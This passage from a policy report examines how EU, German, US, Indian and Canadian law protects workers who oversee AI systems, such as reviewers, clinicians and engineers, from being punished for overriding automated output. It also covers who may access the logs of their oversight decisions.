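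Article 14 also requires the vendor to design any high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

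The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs only if the logs are "under their control" (SpringLex, 2024). If the vendor hosts the system, Article 19 gives the vendor a matching duty. An overseer who wants to prove what she did may have to find out whether the deployer or the vendor holds the log entry, and the Act gives her no right to a copy from either.

Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the duty concerns workers who will be "subject to" the system. That clearly includes a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software, but arguably not a radiologist who reads an AI's findings, because the system assesses her patients. Her employer could therefore conclude that it has no duty to tell her anything about the log.

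None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July through the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* and Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments did not change the text of Articles 12, 14 and 26, but they let the Commission limit the logging and oversight requirements for some regulated products if other safety law gives equivalent protection. Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amendments make clear that they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

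The rules would apply unevenly to the three overseers this report began with. A reviewer who suspends couriers in Europe would probably be covered from 2027, and a clinician whose tool is a medical device from 2028. An engineer who approves a coding agent's commands would usually not be covered, because writing software is not on the high-risk list.

### Whether the AI Act protects an overseer from reprisal

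Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act forbids an employer to punish an overseer for overriding the system. The deployer must give overseers "authority", and one could argue that a reviewer who loses her bonus whenever she overrides the system lacks it. That argument would help a regulator more than the reviewer, because the Act gives her no right to bring a claim herself for a lost bonus or a dismissal.

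An overseer's closest protection is Article 87 of the AI Act, which extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. A worker with reasonable grounds to believe that her employer is breaking the Act can report it internally or to the authorities. If the employer then dismisses her, it must prove that it had another reason.

This protection covers reports of breaches but not overrides. If the clinician from the antibiotic example tells a regulator that her clinic deletes its logs after a month, she is reporting a breach. If she overrides the dose warning forty times because the limit is out of date, she is only doing her job, and a tool with an outdated limit does not necessarily break the Act. Yet the overrides are more likely than the report to annoy a manager who wants staff to follow the tool.

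The Act may protect overseers better when an AI system rates them. A system that evaluates workers' performance can be high-risk under Annex III, so engineers rated by a model from their transcripts could have a right to notice, and the rating could require human oversight. A spreadsheet that divides overrides by proposals would not trigger these protections, because it isn't AI. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) notes that many management tools fall outside the Act's definition. An employer could therefore avoid the rules by using the cruder score.

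### The Platform Work Directive, clause by clause

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, covers automated systems that monitor platform workers or help make decisions about them, whether or not the systems use AI.

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers what the software monitors, why, and who receives the data. For systems that make or support decisions, platforms must also disclose the main parameters, how much each one matters, and the grounds for suspending an account. The Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose similar information to a handful of drivers, but under Article 9 every worker would get it by the first working day and before changes that affect working conditions.

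Article 9 also gives workers a right to take their data elsewhere. The GDPR already has a portability right, but it is limited to data that people "provided" to a company. The directive covers data generated through the person's work, including ratings and reviews. Platforms have to supply free tools for this and, if a worker asks, send the data directly to a third party. A driver could have his data sent to a group such as Worker Info Exchange without the months of form-filling. It is less clear whether a fraud score counts as data generated through his work or as the platform's own inference.

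Under Article 10, only a human being may suspend or dismiss a platform worker. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems and give those people the authority to override automated decisions. The second paragraph protects these overseers from "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for exercising their functions. "Other adverse treatment" is broad enough to cover a lost bonus, a worse shift or a low appraisal, which are the usual ways to discourage overrides.

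The protection from dismissal covers only people whom the platform has charged with "oversight and evaluation" of how automated decisions affect workers. A reviewer who decides on flagged accounts seems to qualify, since the clause mentions overriding automated decisions. But a platform could argue that she only takes the decisions that Article 10 reserves for humans, and that its overseers are the staff who evaluate the system every two years. Article 11 also requires a contact person to discuss a decision with the worker it affects. The contact person needs the same competence, training and authority as an overseer, but Article 11 does not repeat the protection from dismissal.

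An overseer who has the protection may find it hard to enforce. Under Article 23, if a platform worker shows facts that suggest they were dismissed for using their rights under the directive, the platform has to prove another reason. That rule covers people who perform platform work, so it doesn't cover the reviewer in Uber's office, who doesn't drive. Unless national law does more for her, she can't use the Article 23 rule to enforce her own protection.

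Under Article 21 of the EU Platform Work Directive, a court hearing a case about the directive can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence that it controls, including confidential information. A reviewer who says she lost her job over her overrides could ask for her own log and the logs of colleagues who overrode less. A suspended driver could ask for the same logs, which a data access request would not give him. Disclosure helps drivers, but it would probably also expose a reviewer who approved 200 suspensions in an afternoon.

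| | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk AI | Software that monitors platform workers or helps decide about them |
| What workers learn | That a high-risk system will be used on them | What it monitors, who gets the data, the main parameters and their weight |
| Copy of the data | No right in the Act itself | Portable data, including ratings |
| Protection for overseers | Only for reporting a breach | From dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
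| Access to evidence | Regulators can demand logs | Courts can order the platform to disclose |
| Start | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2026, through national laws |

### Four countries out of 27

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), a report for the news site EUobserver. Haász (2026), relaying the findings on the Hungarian site 444, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and a few, such as Sweden and Bulgaria, had met parts of the directive.

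A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, counted only three in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, and Lithuania was not among them. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and that France's labour minister had said his country would be late.

The delay matters because a directive normally creates duties for private companies only once a country has put it into its own law, so a reviewer in Berlin cannot yet rely on Article 10 against her employer. Judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a German court cannot create a protection from dismissal that no German statute contains.

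On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), which mentions no legal action. The Commission can take late states to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them, and Simet and Bacciarelli want it to start doing so promptly. They cite the €34 million that Germany had to pay in 2025 for adopting the whistleblower directive late. Overseers under the AI Act will depend on that directive.

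### The wider proposal that has yet to appear

Most overseers don't work for platforms, so even perfect transposition would leave out the clinician and the engineer. The Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could cover them. In July 2026 it consulted unions and employers on five areas, the first being algorithmic management, including protection from excessive monitoring (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). It promised a proposal before the end of the year. Aloisi and De Stefano report that Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible commissioner, hoped to have it adopted in early December. It was still unpublished on 1 December, when the building workers' federation EFBWW and two other union federations brought 800 workers to the Commission's headquarters.

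Nobody outside the Commission knows how strong the part on algorithms will be. The European Parliament asked for a law on algorithmic management in December 2025. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) reports that the Commission welcomed the idea in its March reply but did not commit to it. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission has not confirmed whether it will propose one directive or several. Parliament and the member states must agree on any proposal, and governments then usually get about two years to adopt it, so it will probably not help an overseer in a hospital before about 2030.

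### What an overseer can already demand under data-protection law

The GDPR applies to every overseer in the EU today, because a log entry with her name or user number is personal data about her. Her employer must tell her what it collects and why and, if she asks, must normally give her a copy within a month. Four rulings by the Court of Justice show how far these rights go.

In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. It held that both his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. An overseer's responses to errors planted to test her are much like exam answers, so she should be able to get both the responses and the marks. The court added that the right to correct inaccurate data does not let a candidate improve his answers afterwards. An overseer could therefore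 have an entry corrected if it names her instead of the colleague who shared her login, but she could not change an approval she regrets.

An overseer also needn't give a reason for requesting her data. In 2023 the court ruled for a German patient who wanted his dental records so that he could bring a claim against his dentist. An overseer in dispute with her employer can therefore use a request to gather evidence. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes unrelated to data protection. Employers often receive requests from staff they have dismissed. Some of those staff do use them mainly to put pressure on the company, but a dismissed overseer's log may be her only evidence.

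In the third case, a customer of a Finnish bank, who had also worked there, asked which employees had looked at his account. In 2023 the court held that he could learn when and why they had looked at it, but could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the bank took the employees' own rights into account. By the same reasoning, a patient could probably learn that someone reviewed an AI's finding about her at 10:42, but would need a better reason to get the clinician's name.

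Also in 2023, the court ruled that a credit score calculated by the German company SCHUFA can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if a manager dismisses whichever overseer ranks last and rarely looks further, the ranking may count as an automated decision, which would give the overseer a right to human intervention.

These rights are weaker against the log itself. Once the AI Act's duty to keep logs begins, an employer can say that the law obliges it to hold them, and the overseer can't have them erased while that duty lasts. Using the log to rank staff is a separate purpose that needs its own legal ground. That is the GDPR's most useful rule for overseers, but Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, observes that the regulation is open to interpretation on which kinds of employee monitoring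 it allows.

Data-protection law also does little to address whether a target is fair. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets. NaviHealth's 1% rule, for example, could have passed a privacy review.

### German works councils and the Hamburg ruling

German workers have a stronger position because they can influence a monitoring system before their employer introduces it. Employees in workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which represents them whether or not they belong to a union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

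The courts interpret "designed to monitor" broadly, to include any system capable of monitoring people, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court applied the rule to the Facebook page of a German blood donation service because visitors could post comments about the staff. By that standard, nearly all oversight logs are covered.

In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court considered whether a company had needed its group works council's consent before it unblocked ChatGPT and published guidelines for its use. Employees could open ChatGPT in a web browser, with private accounts that they set up and paid for themselves, and had to disclose when they had used AI in their work. The council argued that the company had needed its consent, and asked for an urgent order to block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines.

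The court refused. It accepted that OpenAI might record who used ChatGPT and when, but the company could not see those records, so the software did not put employees under pressure from their employer. The company could see browser histories, but it already had an agreement with the council about those. The court regarded the guidelines as instructions about how to do the work, which an employer may give without the council's agreement.

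The decision turned on who could read the log, which makes it easy to apply to other arrangements. This is how the same reasoning would probably work out:

| Arrangement | Who can read an individual's record | Does the works council have a say? |
|---|---|---|
| Private account in a browser | The employee and the vendor | No, on the Hamburg reasoning |
| Company account with searchable prompts | The employer's administrators | Yes |
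| Coding agent that logs approvals on a work laptop | The employer | Yes |
| Vendor sends the employer totals for each team | Only the vendor | Probably, if the team is small enough for pressure to reach each member |

Under the first arrangement, employees keep their prompts from their employer but lose the council's help, and a vendor that has no contract with the company holds records of the company's work. A works council that cares about its members' data might therefore prefer a company account with tight rules. The Hamburg decision is a ruling in urgent proceedings by a court of first instance, so other courts need not follow it.

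A works agreement can decide which fields the software records, who may see names, and when the employer must delete them. Many agreements also ban the use of a system's data to evaluate individuals. But they can offer weak protection when an employer breaches them. One employee sued because his company had tested new personnel software with more real staff data than its works agreement allowed, including his salary and tax number. In 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded him €200. A works council can go to court to stop a forbidden use, but it has to find out about it first, which can be hard because the employer runs the software. Most small German firms have no works council.

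### The United States

American employees generally work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason that no law or contract forbids. An overseer fired for overriding the AI too often usually has no legal claim unless a statute protects her, such as a state law covering nurses who report unsafe care.

The main federal protection for overseers is the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even without a union. It would probably protect two nurses who jointly complain that an alert tool wastes their time, but might not protect one who complains only for herself. An employer with a unionized workforce usually has to bargain over new surveillance. In 1997, the National Labor Relations Board decided that Colgate-Palmolive could not install hidden cameras in a factory without bargaining with the union.

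States have gone further, though less far than the EU. These are the measures that come closest to the position of an overseer:

- California's privacy law, unlike most states', has given employees of larger companies a right to access, correct and delete their personal data since 2023. From January 2027, new rules add duties for companies that use software to replace human decisions about workers. A company escapes those duties if a person who understands the output really reviews it and can change the result.
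- California's legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses Act" in 2025, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it too broad.
- California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks at the companies that develop them. If they report a catastrophic danger, the company may not retaliate. Very few people qualify.
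- Illinois has since January 2026 required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about hiring, discipline or dismissal, and has banned discriminatory uses.
- Colorado adopted a law on automated decisions, including employment decisions, in May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures regarding employment decisions*.

Newsom's complaint about breadth was reasonable. A California Senate committee document on employers' automated systems defines their output as any information, prediction, score or recommendation they generate. That would include the colour of an alert at Penda Health and, read literally, the total on a timesheet.

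These laws mostly protect people from a machine's decisions about them. But a human manager may punish an overseer for disagreeing with the machine's output. Only the California law on advanced models deals with anything similar, and it applies to only a few companies.

### India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 normally requires an organisation to get a person's consent before using their personal data. An exception in Section 7 allows processing "for the purposes of employment" or to protect an employer from loss or liability, for example by preventing corporate espionage or protecting trade secrets. An employer could probably log an engineer's approvals under this exception without her consent.

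Section 11 gives people a right to learn what data an organisation holds about them, but only from organisations to which they gave consent or volunteered the data. Section 12, on correction and erasure, has the same limit. An employee therefore appears to have none of these rights over data that her employer processes under the employment exception. Under the GDPR, an employer that doesn't need consent still has to answer an access request.

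Under rules published in November 2025, most of the duties on organisations apply from May 2027. Under the Act, penalties go to the state, and the person harmed has no right to compensation.

The government insists that ASHAs are volunteers, so it may not be able to justify an attendance app as being for the purposes of employment. It would then need their consent or one of the Act's exceptions for public bodies, which are so wide that this argument may never help an ASHA in court. A health department would still find it awkward to argue that ASHAs are employees in order to track them while paying them as volunteers.

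### The Toronto school bus drivers' clause

Where the law gives workers little protection, they can try to get it by contract. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Act lets member states and unions set rules that favour workers more. School bus drivers in Toronto won a clause in their 2026 agreement that bars their employer from disciplining them based solely on automated scores. Software scores these drivers and they don't oversee it, but overseers would need a similar clause.

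The strength of just-cause protection is that someone other than the employer can enforce it. In a unionised Canadian workplace, a driver can challenge discipline before an independent arbitrator, and the employer has to show just cause. If the employer's only evidence is a harsh-braking score, the driver wins. She doesn't have to prove that the software was wrong, which would be nearly impossible without its maker's records.

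Its weakness is the word "sole". An employer can satisfy the clause by adding almost anything, such as a supervisor's note that he has looked at the score and agrees with it. Uber also had people review its software's decisions about drivers, but a court found their role little more than symbolic. An arbitrator who followed the SCHUFA reasoning would ask how strongly the supervisor had relied on the score, but one who read the clause literally would count the score and the note as two pieces of evidence and find the clause satisfied.

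The Teamsters union's national agreement with the American parcel company UPS bars the company from dismissing a driver based solely on GPS tracking data, except for dishonesty. For other offences that deserve dismissal, UPS must confirm the violation by direct observation or other corroborating evidence. A supervisor's opinion of the GPS data would not be enough, because the supervisor has not observed the violation.

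The Toronto clause is also limited to discipline. A driver with a low score could still miss out on a better route or some overtime, unless another part of the agreement prevents it. A ban on "other adverse treatment", like the one in Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, would close that gap.

Such a clause, adapted for overseers, might forbid the employer to use anyone's override rate in decisions about discipline, pay, promotion or assignments. The employer could act against an overseer over a particular decision only after an independent expert had reviewed the case and found that no careful colleague would have made that decision. The overseer would see the log entry and the expert's opinion before the employer acted. A clinic could accept this if it already rechecks a sample of decisions, as it should to know whether its tool works. An employer that checks nothing would find the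 clause expensive, though much of the expense would come from checking the tool.

### What employers and vendors object to

Employers' organisations argue that Europe has enough rules. BusinessEurope, which represents them in Brussels, warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness, and considers European jobs generally good, according to Pape. The rules do overlap. A platform that uses AI to rate couriers may soon have to follow the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive for the same log, each with its own wording and start date. This overlap is a good reason to write one consistent set of rules, but it doesn't justify leaving out overseers, whom none of the three laws protects outside platform work.

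In a statement published by industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) answers that softer measures have failed and that only binding legislation will change poor conditions. Comparing countries that have bargaining rights with those that rely on guidance would be a good test of this claim. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers about new technology improved the quality of their jobs and kept the productivity gains. These firms are probably better employers than most, since they agreed to the experiment, but the result still counts against the claim that consultation makes AI less productive.

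A developer can learn from an overseer's correction without knowing her name, so limits on records need not make AI products less safe, despite vendors' objections. A contract can also forbid the vendor to rate her. Vendors sometimes need to know that the same person made fifty corrections, because she may be mistaken, but they can identify her by a code instead of her name.

Security is a better argument for keeping names. If an attacker steals an engineer's login and approves a dangerous command, investigators need to know quickly whose account it was. Employers can keep the names for this purpose and record everyone who looks them up. Aviation's gatekeepers work on the same principle. This safeguard works only if someone checks the record of lookups, and an employer that checks itself has a reason to be lenient.

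The strongest objection to protecting overseers is that it would also protect bad ones. A hospital has to be able to remove a radiologist who approves everything unread. Article 10 leaves room for this, since it protects people "where they exercise their functions", and signing without looking is hardly oversight. But an employer that wants to get rid of a stubborn reviewer will rarely write that she overrode too often. It will say that she was slow or hard to work with, or cite late paperwork, as naviHealth partly did when it dismissed Amber Lynch. The complaint about slowness may be true, because reading the files takes time.

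A court can't settle such a dispute from the wording of the protection alone, so the outcome depends largely on who has to prove what. Countries still drafting their platform laws could give overseers the rule that Article 23 gives drivers. A dismissed reviewer would have to show facts suggesting that her overrides were the reason, such as a warning about her numbers shortly before the dismissal. The platform, which holds the log, would then have to prove that it dismissed her for another reason.
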